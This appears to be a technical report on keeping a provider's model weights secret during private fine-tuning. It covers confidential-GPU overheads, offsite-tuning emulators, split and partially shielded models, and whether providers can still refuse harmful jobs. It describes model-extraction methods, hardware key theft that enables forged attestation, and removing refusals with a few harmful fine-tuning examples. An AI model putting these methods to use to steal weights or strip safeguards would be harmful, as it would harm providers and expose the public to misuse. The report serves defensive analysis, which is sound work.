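Training usually involves more traffic between GPUs than inference does. In the most common arrangement, each GPU holds a copy of the model, works on different examples, and exchanges gradients with the others at every step. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, counted the encryption this requires. If n GPUs pass gradients around a ring, and each step involves k exchanges, the number of encryption and decryption operations per GPU is

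4 × k × (n − 1)

For GPT2-XL on four GPUs, k was 142, which gives 1,704 operations per step.

Across six models, a training step on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long as without protection, and for GPT2-XL it took 41.6 times as long. With the gradients combined into fewer, larger messages, a GPT2-XL step took 3.03 times as long on four GPUs and 1.62 times as long on two. Dividing the weights between the GPUs, instead of keeping a full copy on each, was only 21% slower on two GPUs.

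The 2026 results are much better. Asad and Grunseid trained on eight B200 GPUs, and protection made each step of their 41-billion-weight model 13% longer, at 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. Steps of their mixture-of-experts model took 11% longer. Using 8-bit numbers for part of the calculation should speed training up, but it increased the slowdown from protection to 24% and made each protected step slower than with 16-bit numbers.

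Hardware probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. When Lee and colleagues ran their tests, NVIDIA hadn't released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own encryption program to run on the GPUs. They checked it against real confidential hardware with one GPU, but couldn't check the traffic between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown. Blackwell GPUs have NVIDIA's own encryption for that traffic, which slowed group exchanges by only about 10% in Asad and Grunseid's measurements. Those measurements are the better guide to current machines, although they come from a single study.

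Neither study reports a test with LoRA, which could reduce the overhead considerably. Lee and colleagues exchanged up to 6 GB of gradients per step for their GPT-2 models. With LoRA, GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model need to exchange gradients only for the small added matrices, usually a few megabytes. But if the model is too big for one GPU, the GPUs also have to exchange the layers' activations, which LoRA doesn't make smaller. A large closed model would therefore probably still train about 10% slower.

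For jobs that need several machines, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second normally.

Attestation adds very little time. Schambach and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds to attest the CPU, the GPU and the program together. They ran the checks on one machine with the certificates already stored, so a real network would add some delay. However, a job needs attestation only when it starts.

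### Turning slowdowns into prices

If a cloud charges the same hourly rate with and without protection, training that takes 13% longer costs 13% more. In the worst inference test with stock software, the B200 produced 6,805 tokens per second instead of 11,137, a 39% drop that raises the cost per token by 64% at the same hourly rate. A higher rate for confidential machines would add to these costs, though Cohere charges nothing extra for its enclaves.

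A hospital that writes only a few letters at a time might not need a confidential GPU to run a small model. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of generating a million tokens with Llama 2 7B on a rented H100 and on Intel processors at Google Cloud's discounted rates for spare capacity. Both ran in confidential mode. With small batches, the GPU cost up to twice as much. Larger batches and longer inputs favoured the GPU, and the costs were equal at 128 simultaneous requests. The comparison covers only inference. Training does much more calculation per token, which generally favours GPUs.

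The table shows who bears the main costs of each design. In an enclave, the contract decides who rents the machine.

| Design | Main costs to the user | Main costs to the provider | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | Fees for training and use | Machines for training and use, which the fees pay for | About 4 MB of text per million tokens |
| Offsite tuning | A GPU large enough for the emulator and adapters | Building an emulator for each base model; running the plug-in models | One exchange of files: 3.5 GB for OPT-1.3B, 21.8 GB for OPT-6.7B |
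| Split fine-tuning | A GPU for a few layers; a fast connection; a network delay for every token the finished model writes | Running the middle layers during both training and use | About 33 GB per million training tokens at a width of 4,096 |
| Enclave fine-tuning | Rent, if the user hires the machine, including 10–13% more training time on eight B200s | Preparing a training program that both sides accept; rent, if the provider supplies the machine | The encrypted records, plus one transfer of the weights if the machine is outside the provider's data centre |

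## Can a user recover the hidden weights?

Hosted fine-tuning gives the user only a model's answers. The other designs can give the user more, such as a weakened copy of the model, a stream of activations, or a machine that holds the encrypted weights. A user could try to reconstruct the provider's model from any of these.

A user could try to recover the hidden weights exactly or make a functional copy of the model. Exact recovery means getting the provider's own weights, or weights that produce exactly the same outputs. A functional copy has different weights but gives similar answers, and it's usually much easier to make. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines model extraction as replicating what a model does, and uses "fidelity" for how closely the copy matches the original.

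Every arrangement, including the hosted one, allows some copying, because a user can train another model on the original model's answers. Providers can try to make their answers less useful for this. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such defences can look effective at first but fail once the copier trains its model further with reinforcement learning.

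### Counting the layers in an emulator

With an undistilled emulator, the user already has exact copies of many of the provider's layers and doesn't need to recover them.

| Emulator | Layers handed over unchanged | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, OPT-6.7B, undistilled | 22 of 32 | 69% |
| Shi and colleagues, OPT-6.7B | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Xiao and colleagues, BLOOM-7.1B, undistilled | 16 of 30 | 53% |
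| Xiao and colleagues, OPT-1.3B, distilled | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Xiao and colleagues, GPT2-XL, distilled | 4 of 48 | 8% |

The user also gets the table that turns tokens into numbers and the matrix that turns the last activations into scores, since the emulator can't run without them.

The first emulator in the table lacks ten layers, which hold about 2 billion weights. The file doesn't contain those weights in any form, so the user would have to train replacements. But the even-spacing rule never drops two neighbouring layers in this case, so each missing layer has a known layer on either side.

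Two emulators of the same model can also each contain layers that the other lacks. Shi and colleagues used three adapter layers at each end and kept 14 layers in the middle. If they spaced those 14 by the same rule as Xiao and colleagues, their emulator includes seven of the ten layers missing from Xiao and colleagues' emulator. Someone with both would have 29 of OPT-6.7B's 32 layers. A provider that offers emulators in several sizes should therefore count the layers it has disclosed across all its customers.

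After distillation, only the four adapter layers are exact copies. But the adjusted middle layers may still be close to the originals, and distillation also makes the emulator a better functional copy.

Rank reduction hides part of a matrix. The pieces that the provider keeps are exact, but they don't determine the ones it discards. GradOT keeps 409 of the 2,048 pieces in each of OPT-1.3B's frozen attention matrices, which leaves

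(2,048 − 409)² ≈ 2.7 million

numbers unknown out of 4.2 million, or 64%. However, GradOT and ScaleOT reduce the rank only of the attention matrices, and the feed-forward matrices hold two-thirds of the weights in an OPT layer. The feed-forward channels that GradOT keeps are exact. With ScaleOT's default settings on OPT-6.7B, the user gets four complete layers and the exact feed-forward parts of 20 more, or about 54% of all the weights in the layers. Yao and colleagues describe higher compression as better privacy, but more than half of the weights are still exact at this setting.

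An emulator can perform poorly and still contain most of the full model's layers. The undistilled OPT-6.7B emulator contained 69% of them, but before tuning it scored only 28.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage from four options. Guessing would score about 25%, and the full model scored 50.5%. This is a counterexample to Shi and colleagues' suggestion that an emulator's poor performance might indicate a lower risk of reverse engineering.

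Xiao and colleagues left it to future research to find out whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the emulator and adapter. Nearly four years after the first paper, no one appears to have published an attempt to rebuild a model from an offsite-tuning emulator.

### Training a replacement for the middle layers

In a U-shaped split, the hospital never receives the middle layers, but it sees the activations that go into them and the ones that come out. If the middle layers were a single matrix W, with input a and output b = Wa, the hospital could recover W exactly. Each row of a matrix with 4,096 columns has 4,096 unknown numbers, and every token supplies one equation per row, so the activations from 4,096 sufficiently varied tokens would determine the whole matrix.

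A real middle section has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so there is no comparable formula. The user would have to train a replacement on the inputs and outputs they have seen, and they might have plenty. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the middle 28 layers hold about 5.7 billion weights. The user receives 4,096 output numbers for each token, so after 1.4 million tokens they have as many output numbers as there are hidden weights, and as many again in gradients. With 10,000 training examples of 1,000 tokens each, this happens early in the first pass over the data. The weights may still be hard to recover, but the provider can't assume that a lack of data will protect them.

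Gradients are especially informative because they describe how the hidden layers respond to small changes in their input. In *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) used gradients to copy the provider's part of VGG-11, a small image classifier. When the provider held five layers, the copy was over 90% accurate, less than 2% below the original.

Methods for exact recovery have worked only on small, simple networks. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, give five reasons why these methods don't extend to commercial language models:

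- The models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to the input and watch the effect.
- They use different nonlinear steps from the ones that the methods exploit.
- They contain attention and other components that the methods can't handle.
- They are vastly larger.
- They return numbers with limited precision.

Split fine-tuning removes the first obstacle, because the user sends activations and could change them by any amount it liked. The other four remain.

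Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, ran the closest experiment on large language models. They studied models that run on a customer's premises with some layers hidden in secure hardware. Their attacker knows the design of the hidden layers, can see their output, and has the weights of all the other layers. The attacker replaces the hidden layers with randomly initialised ones and trains the resulting model to match the original. The table gives the copy's score as a percentage of the original's, averaged over 16 tests.

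| Hidden part | Llama2-70B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last layer | 77.9% | 86.5% | 73.7% | 88.9% |
| The first one or two layers | 21.9% | 25.3% | 22.5% | 23.9% |
| All but the first six layers | 21.8% | 24.4% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| Everything | 22.8% | 25.9% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

A copy that scores about 22% is useless, because the score comes mostly from multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some marks. The same copies scored almost zero on maths and code. Hiding all but the first six layers, the arrangement most similar to split fine-tuning, worked as well as hiding the whole model. Huang and colleagues also trained the replacement layers directly on the hidden part's outputs, as a user in split fine-tuning could, but on Llama2-70B the copy again scored only 22.3%.

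However, these attacks were fairly small. Most used 51,000 examples, and the attacker had no gradients. On Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues increased the number of examples to 500,000. The copy's score rose from 86.5% to 96.9% when just the last layer was hidden, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% when the hidden layers were at the start.

The random starting point may have mattered more than the number of examples. Huang and colleagues found that they could predict the copy's final score from how badly the model performed with random layers before any training. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.98 on four models, which suggests that training did little to overcome a bad start. A user of an offsite-tuning emulator would have a better start, because the emulator already works to some extent without its missing layers. These results therefore don't show that the gaps in an emulator are hard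 to fill.

### What logits reveal about the last layer

A user who sees only the model's outputs can still recover a small part of it, if the outputs include logits. The last step in a language model multiplies the final activations g, a list of h numbers, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = Wg

The result, z, is the list of logits. The vocabulary is much larger than the model's width, h. For example, one LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

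Suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of "tablet", "tab" and "pill", and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If g is (2, 1), the logits are (2, 1, 3). If g is (0, 4), they are (0, 4, 4). The third logit is always the sum of the first two. Someone who saw only the logits could work out from this pattern that the model has a width of two.

The same thing happens in a large model. Each new list of logits adds information until there are h independent lists, and every later list is a combination of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues counted the independent lists for six open models, and for five of them the count differed from the true width by at most one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

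The logits also reveal W, up to a linear transformation. For any invertible matrix G with h rows and columns,

Wg = (WG)(G⁻¹g)

so WG explains the logits exactly as well as W does, and the attacker can't tell which one the provider has. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains how to narrow this down. Modern models scale g to a fixed length before the last step, which leaves only rotations of W as possibilities. The logits can't narrow it down any further, because rotating both W and g leaves every output unchanged.

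In early 2024, OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues combined these features to reconstruct the remaining logits. They recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed both widths. They estimated that extracting the full last layers of those two versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it.

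OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence Carlini and colleagues had suggested was to refuse requests that use both features at once, which would make the attack ten times as expensive.

The last layer holds a very small share of the model's weights, about 262 million in LLaMA-65B, or 0.4% of the total. Offsite tuning and the U-shaped split make this attack unnecessary because the provider gives the user the last layer at the start.

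Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to the layer below the last. Khilar's toy model helps explain why. It has a width of 64, but its inputs vary in only eight directions. In one of that layer's matrices, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers can change freely without affecting any output, so no amount of querying could recover them. Real language models may use far more of their width, so the proportion could be very different. But weights that never affect the output don't matter to someone who only wants a functional copy.

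### Comparing several tuned models

A provider might think it safe to give out tuned versions of a model as long as it keeps the original. With LoRA, this can fail once several versions are available. When the provider merges the small trained matrices into the original ones, the tuned models have weights

W₁ = W₀ + B₁A₁, W₂ = W₀ + B₂A₂, W₃ = W₀ + B₃A₃, …

An attacker who has only W₁ can't separate W₀ from the change. But each change has a very low rank, so an attacker with several tuned models can look for a single matrix that differs from each of them by only a low-rank change.

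*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) reports a successful test of this idea on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using five LoRA versions from an online marketplace. On a measure of how different two models' images look, the tuned versions scored 0.514 against the original. Averaging the five models reduced this only to 0.482. The recovered model scored 0.009, so its images looked almost the same as the original's.

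This attack requires the merged weights, which a hosted service does not release. A LoRA file alone isn't enough either, since it contains B and A but not W₀. The original weights would be at risk if a provider gave several hospitals their own merged layers and relied on the tuning to disguise the originals.

### Undoing the disguises in partial shielding

If a partially shielded model runs on the user's machine, the provider has to disguise the weights that sit on the ordinary GPU. It can shuffle each matrix and keep the correct order secret in the enclave. The enclave then rearranges the activations to match and masks them with noise it can later remove, so that an observer can't see how they were rearranged.

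Removing fresh noise from the result takes the enclave as much work as the multiplication it was meant to avoid. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) found that doing this work made LLaMA-3 8B 37 to 55 times slower. With a typical prompt, the first token took 187 seconds instead of 3.6. Designers can avoid this delay by preparing a few lists of noise in advance, perhaps ten, and mixing them in random proportions each time.

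But the mixed noise isn't random enough. Suppose the enclave wants to hide two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its noise is always some multiple c of the list (1, 2). The GPU receives x₁ + c and x₂ + 2c. Twice the first number minus the second is

2(x₁ + c) − (x₂ + 2c) = 2x₁ − x₂

so the noise has cancelled out, whatever c was. With ten lists of several thousand numbers each, the noise is still confined to ten directions. An attacker who learns those directions can cancel the noise, find the secret order and put the weights back in place.

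Saini and colleagues tested this attack on simulated versions of the protection. Recovering the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B took about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take just over three hours. A layer of the 405-billion-weight LLaMA-3.1 took about 101 minutes. The recovery was exact, so the rebuilt 8B model was as accurate as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version. Preparing more lists of noise only made the attack take proportionally longer.

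Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that several other published schemes disguise the weights with some combination of four tricks: reordering a matrix's columns, multiplying each column by a secret number, changing a small fraction of the entries, and adding a low-rank matrix. None of these fully hides a column's direction. For example, multiplying the column (1, 2) by 3 gives (3, 6), which points the same way.

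Zhou and colleagues' attacker knows which public model the provider started from, matches the disguised columns to the public ones, and removes most of the disguise. Fine-tuning the result on a small amount of data, typically less than 1% of the original training set, then produces a functional copy. Zhou and colleagues tested the attack only on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. It mainly threatens companies that fine-tune an open model and want to keep their version secret. If a provider has never released its base model, this attacker has nothing to match the columns against, but keeping the base model private wouldn't stop the attack on precomputed noise.

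Zhou and colleagues also propose two new kinds of disguise. With these, the copy was on average no better than one made only by querying the model. But they didn't test an attack designed to defeat the new disguises, and researchers broke many earlier disguises with attacks of that kind. The weights don't need to be disguised on a GPU with a confidential mode.

### Attacking the hardware

Someone with physical access to a machine can also use power analysis, which starts by recording a chip's electricity use many times while it works. The attacker then makes several guesses at a secret number, predicts how the power use should vary if each guess is right, and checks which prediction best fits the recordings. This is an established way to extract encryption keys.

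It works much worse on neural networks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements and counted how many recordings it needed to build a copy as accurate as the original.

| Target | Noise-free recordings needed |
|---|---|
| A key for AES, a standard encryption method | Fewer than 10 |
| An image model with 8 layers | 5,000 |
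| VGG-11, with 11 layers | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, with 21 layers | More than 200,000 |

The number of recordings needed grew exponentially with the number of layers and depended little on the total number of weights. With a realistic level of noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings.

Rounding is one reason the weights are hard to recover from power use. In a common 16-bit format, the next number after 8 is about 8.008. If a running total stands at 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so different guesses for a weight give the same predicted power use. Data also becomes less varied deeper in the network, which gives the attacker less to compare. Qaiss and colleagues found that approximate copies needed orders of magnitude fewer recordings than exact ones, but even approximate copies were infeasible for ResNet-18. Large language models are deeper than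 ResNet-18, so this technique looks impractical against them.

Stealing the enclave's keys is a much more serious threat, because the attacker doesn't have to work out the weights one by one. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack works because Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is deterministic. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted value, so an attacker can gradually build a dictionary of what the encrypted values stand for.

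The researchers extracted secret keys from machines protected by Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including the keys that sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with these keys can also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI programs without any protection. The provider relies on attestation to decide whether to release the key to the weights. With a stolen signing key, the hospital's machine could send a forged report from an ordinary, unprotected program. The report would have a valid signature and the right hashes, so the provider's server would release the key, and the user would have an exact copy of the model.

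Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier, but they worked on older Intel servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5. Intel (2025) replied that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

An attacker may also be able to get the weights without a forged report. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted data.

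TEE.fail requires physical access, so the weights are most at risk when the machine is on the hospital's premises. To guard against this, a provider would have to release its keys only to particular machines in buildings it trusts, and confirm their locations without relying on the attestation report.

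## What can a user do with a released emulator alone?

In offsite tuning, the user is supposed to train the adapter and send it back. But the adapter and emulator together form a working language model. Once the hospital has downloaded them, it can train them on anything, keep the result and never contact the provider again. Handing over an emulator is therefore a small open-weight release to one customer rather than the public.

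If the tuned emulator wrote good enough discharge letters, an honest hospital might run it on its own computers so that new patients' details never reached the provider. The provider would lose a paying customer, which is what Xiao and colleagues' second condition is meant to prevent. A malicious user could train the same files to write scam messages or harmful code, and the provider wouldn't see the training data, the adapter or the output.

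### Emulators that pass the usual test

The usual test of model privacy asks whether the tuned emulator scores below the plug-in model. This doesn't measure how capable the emulator is. An emulator can pass and still outperform the model that the provider started with. Here are the average scores that Yao and colleagues list in the GradOT paper for five emulators of OPT-1.3B, over the usual eight question sets:

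| Emulator | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Offsite tuning, not distilled | 28.2% | 43.2% |
| CRaSh | 34.3% | 43.6% |
| GradOT | 27.3% | 45.0% |
| ScaleOT | 32.6% | 46.2% |
| Offsite tuning, distilled | 39.2% | 46.6% |

All five tuned emulators pass, since each scored 2.4 to 4.8 points below its plug-in model. But all five also beat the untuned full model, which averaged 42.5%.

Yao and colleagues cite GradOT's low score before tuning as a sign of better privacy. For misuse this is the wrong number to look at, because a user who wants to misuse an emulator will train it first. GradOT's emulator was the weakest of the five on arrival and gained almost 18 points from training, which put it ahead of two others. (CRaSh's untuned average may be too high. Three of its eight scores are almost identical to the full model's, which looks like a copying error.)

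The same thing happened with LLaMA-7B, where GradOT's emulator keeps about 70% of the weights. The tuned emulator averaged 52.1% and the untuned full model 49.8%. The emulator led only because of WebQuestions, where it scored 29.6% and the full model scored zero. On the other seven sets, the emulator averaged 55.3% and the full model 56.9%. The emulator was furthest behind on HellaSwag (49.4% against 56.4%) and ARC-Challenge (32.6% against 38.2%). So tuning taught the emulator how to answer, but didn't restore everything it lost in compression.

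Fan and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their FedProxy stand-ins, which have half the layers of the full model. Users train every layer of these stand-ins, so the results are closer to what a determined user could achieve.

| Model used alone | Question answering | GLUE | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, untuned | 46.0% | 54.9% | 50.5% |
| Its proxy, untuned | 22.4% | 52.1% | 37.3% |
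| Its proxy, tuned | 42.6% | 86.0% | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B, untuned | 60.2% | 72.9% | 66.5% |
| Its proxy, untuned | 25.1% | 44.2% | 34.6% |
| Its proxy, tuned | 47.1% | 85.6% | 66.4% |

On GLUE, both tuned proxies even beat their plug-in models, which scored 80.4% and 84.5%. FedProxy therefore fails the usual test on these tasks. A customer who only needed to classify sentences would have no reason to return anything to the provider.

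Fan and colleagues conclude that the proxy is "not a powerful standalone model", but they base this on the untuned scores. Before tuning, both proxies answered questions about as well as someone guessing. Afterwards, the LLaMA2 proxy scored 14 points higher overall than the model it came from. The tuning didn't take much data or equipment. The training sets had at most 5,000 examples each, and the researchers used machines with four or eight V100s, a GPU NVIDIA introduced in 2017. They define protection as reducing direct exposure of the full model, and say they offer no formal guarantee.

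As with GradOT, the gains depended on the task. On question answering, both tuned proxies still scored below the untouched full models, the Mistral one by 13 points. A few thousand examples taught a damaged model to classify sentences but did not restore its general knowledge.

### Comparing emulators with open models

A capable emulator adds to the danger only if, after similar training, it does something harmful better than the open-weight models the user could otherwise get and run. Anyone who wants to mass-produce scam messages, for example, can already download an open-weight model and fine-tune it.

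By this standard, the emulators in these experiments look harmless. The tuned emulator of OPT-6.7B averaged 50.2%, about the same as a fully fine-tuned OPT-1.3B at 49.9%, although it had more than three times as many weights. Yao and colleagues also tuned an emulator of LLaMA-13B, and it did worse on all four question sets than the smaller LLaMA-7B did after GradOT tuning:

| | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | WebQuestions |
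|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator of LLaMA-13B, tuned | 32.6% | 66.7% | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, tuned with GradOT | 33.8% | 72.8% | 41.7% | 38.3% |

A user who could download LLaMA-7B would gain nothing on these tests from the bigger model's emulator. This is expected, because a small model learns to use its weights well during pre-training, whereas an emulator is a large model with parts missing.

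These comparisons probably understate what a misuser could do, because the tests involved training only the four adapter layers, and a user could train the rest too. A user who has also returned an adapter and has access to the plug-in model could collect that model's answers and train the emulator on them. The emulator would be a better starting point for such copying than an unrelated model.

The result also depends on how far the provider's model is ahead of the open ones. If it isn't ahead, its emulator adds almost nothing to what people can already do. But suppose a leading closed model scored 85 on a test of software tasks and the best open model scored 65. An emulator that lost 10 points in compression would still be well ahead of the open model, while one that lost 30 would be behind. We can't tell from experiments on models with 7 or 13 billion weights which to expect.

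Compression damaged general knowledge and performance on harder questions more than simple classification. This is a weak reason for optimism, because the most worrying uses of a leading model, such as finding new ways to break into computer systems, presumably need the abilities that compression damages most. But the evidence comes from short tests on old models. An average over eight question sets would also not show whether a narrow skill that a user might care about had survived.

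A provider could release emulators only for models that open-weight developers have already matched. That would be safe by this comparison, but the hospital could then download the open model and tune it directly, without losing any quality by using an emulator. Customers who need a model with no open equivalent have the most to gain from offsite tuning, but emulators of those models are also the riskiest to release.

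The provider still keeps some control that it would lose by publishing the weights. It can choose its customers, limit use by contract, and give each customer only the emulator it needs. These measures work on a hospital with a reputation to protect, but not on someone who steals the file from the hospital. The provider also can't withdraw an emulator after it has leaked.

### Raising the emulator's loss

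Zhong and colleagues designed LLEOT, published in July 2026, with this problem in mind. They argue that existing emulators often keep substantial abilities of their own and that people could misuse them. Their method, loss landscape elevation, tries to keep the emulator's loss above the full model's by a fixed margin. In its ideal form, for any adapter weights a,

ℓ_emulator(a) = ℓ_full(a) + c

where c is the margin. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradients, so the hospital would train the adapter exactly as if it had the full model. In the earlier toy example, an ordinary emulator led the adapter weight to 2.5 when the correct value was 2. An emulator with a fixed margin would lead it to 2 and stop there, with a loss of c instead of zero.

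The margin makes the emulator worse at predicting text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so

perplexity_emulator = e^c × perplexity_full

A margin of 1 raises a perplexity of 13 to about 35, and a margin of 2 raises it to about 96. The handicap should also remain after the hospital tunes the adapter, since the equation holds for every setting of the adapter. This would be an improvement on GradOT, whose emulator started out weak but recovered once someone trained its adapters.

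A real emulator can only approximate this. The margin would have to stay nearly constant for all the adapter weights the hospital's training produces, and on patient records the provider has never seen. Zhong and colleagues report strong adaptation and effective protection against misuse, and they published their code, so others can check how constant the margin stays.

A higher loss doesn't always mean that the model has lost any ability, however. Suppose the full model gives "tablet" a probability of 60%, "tab" 30% and "pill" 10%. A provider could make an emulator that halves all three and puts the remaining 50% on a meaningless token that never appears in real text:

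| | tablet | tab | pill | Meaningless token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Emulator | 30% | 15% | 5% | 50% |
| Emulator with that token banned | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

The emulator's loss is higher than the full model's by the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, whichever word is correct. Its perplexity is double the full model's and its gradients are identical, so it meets both of LLEOT's aims perfectly. But the user can recover the full model's predictions by banning one token. A multiple-choice test would show no handicap even without the ban, because it only compares the probabilities of the options.

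This example shows that a loss margin and matching gradients don't prove that an emulator is safe to release. One also has to know whether compression removed the abilities or only hid them. The trick in the example is too simple for any sensible provider to use, and LLEOT works differently.

### Undoing the handicap

The guarantee in the equation covers only the adapter weights. If the user also trains the frozen middle layers, the margin can change. Ordinary training on public text would favor any change to those layers that lowered the loss, including changes that removed the handicap.

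How much training this takes should depend on what the provider did to the emulator. If the abilities are still present but masked, a small amount of data may be enough. If the provider removed the layers that held them, the user has to teach the model again, which could take a great deal of training for knowledge that the provider spent months pre-training. FedProxy's proxies fit the second description. Training every layer brought their classification scores close to those of a fully tuned model, but left their question answering far behind. The abstract of the LLEOT paper describes a weaker emulator with good gradients, but doesn't claim that the emulator would stay weak if its middle layers were retrained.

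A provider could also try to make the emulator resist particular kinds of training. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes such a defence for released models. A special layer blocks the gradients from harmful examples, so training on them has little effect, but lets through those from safe examples. A second component reverses the layer's effect on the forward pass, which keeps the model's answers unchanged. One of the paper's tests sets the threshold to block 95% of harmful examples and measures how many safe ones still get through as the user continues safe training.

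This defence would suit offsite tuning well if it worked on an emulator, because the hospital could still train on its letters. But the user has the whole file and can edit it. If the two components cancel each other out, deleting both should leave a model that gives the same answers and can be trained on anything. The defence would need to prevent this, for example by making the components hard to separate from the rest of the model. It would also need to detect harmful examples from an emulator's activations, which compression has distorted.

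### Testing harmful training directly

Neither the FedProxy experiments nor the main GradOT experiments include harmful fine-tuning. The experiments use question answering and sentence classification tasks, so they show that a user can make an emulator much more capable, but not how dangerous it would become. They also don't measure whether an emulator still refuses harmful requests when the user receives it, or how many fine-tuning examples would remove those refusals.

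A provider could test this before releasing an emulator. It would give a team the files a customer receives and let them train every layer, with a budget that a serious misuser might have. The team would train the best open-weight models the same way and compare all the models on the harmful tasks the provider worries about. The provider would have to repeat the test for each new base model and for each change to the compression method that made the emulator better for training adapters.

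## Can the provider still refuse a harmful job?

A provider can refuse a harmful fine-tuning job when deciding whether to accept the user and the data, during training, when testing the result, or when serving the finished model. Hosted fine-tuning allows refusal at all four stages. The private designs make it harder at some of them, mostly by hiding the data from the provider.

| Moment | Hosted | Offsite | Split | Enclave |
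|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the user and data | Can vet the user and read the data | Can vet the user but never sees the data | Can vet the user; can read the data only if the activations are undefended | Can vet the user; agreed code can check the data without the provider reading it |
| During training | Controls the training and can add safeguards | Has no control | Can stop taking part | Can build safeguards into the agreed program |
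| Testing the result | Can test the tuned model with the data as a guide | Can test the plug-in model, but without the data | Can't run the whole model unless the user sends its layers | Agreed code can run the tests and report a verdict |
| Serving the model | Can filter answers or withdraw the model | The same, while the model stays on its machines | Can stop running the middle layers, but doesn't receive the answers as text | Can withhold keys, but can't recall keys it has released |

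### How little data it takes

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed a model's safeguards with 10 training examples, according to *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025). OpenAI requires at least 10 examples in a training file, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*, so a provider can't prevent such attacks by keeping jobs small.

More recent models are also vulnerable. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 300 harmful examples each. Afterwards, the models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in one test. Yet a simple classifier that read the models' activations could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, as it could before the training. The fine-tuning had mostly broken the link between recognising a harmful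 request and refusing it.

The damage also spread beyond the subject of the training data. Tian and colleagues tuned one model on three harmful datasets and tested whether it would write malicious code. The dataset of general harmful instructions did more damage than the two about cybersecurity. A provider therefore can't assume that a job about medicine will affect only the model's answers about medicine.

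An honest hospital could cause a milder version of this by accident. *DataShield* (2026) examines how harmless training data can make a model more compliant in general, including with harmful requests. It identifies a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to complying rather than refusing, and measures how far each training example would push the model in that direction. Before training, the provider can remove the examples that would push it furthest.

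### Vetting the user

The provider can check who the customer is under every design, because this doesn't involve the training data. It can ask for proof of identity, limit the service to certain kinds of organisation, and write permitted uses into the contract. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was moving to gated general availability, so Microsoft still chooses which customers can use it.

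Vetting is probably the strongest check available at the start of an offsite tuning job, but it does little to prevent accidents or to stop someone who has stolen a hospital's login. The provider also has to decide whether to refuse the job before it sends the emulator, because the user can then train it where the provider can't see.

### Screening the data

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider can check the customer's training file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a system for GPT-4o and GPT-4 models that looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts. If it finds content above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the problem. Customers can't change the thresholds. OpenAI also blocks training files with too many examples that violate its policies.

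These checks catch openly harmful files, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how researchers have repeatedly got harmful jobs past them.

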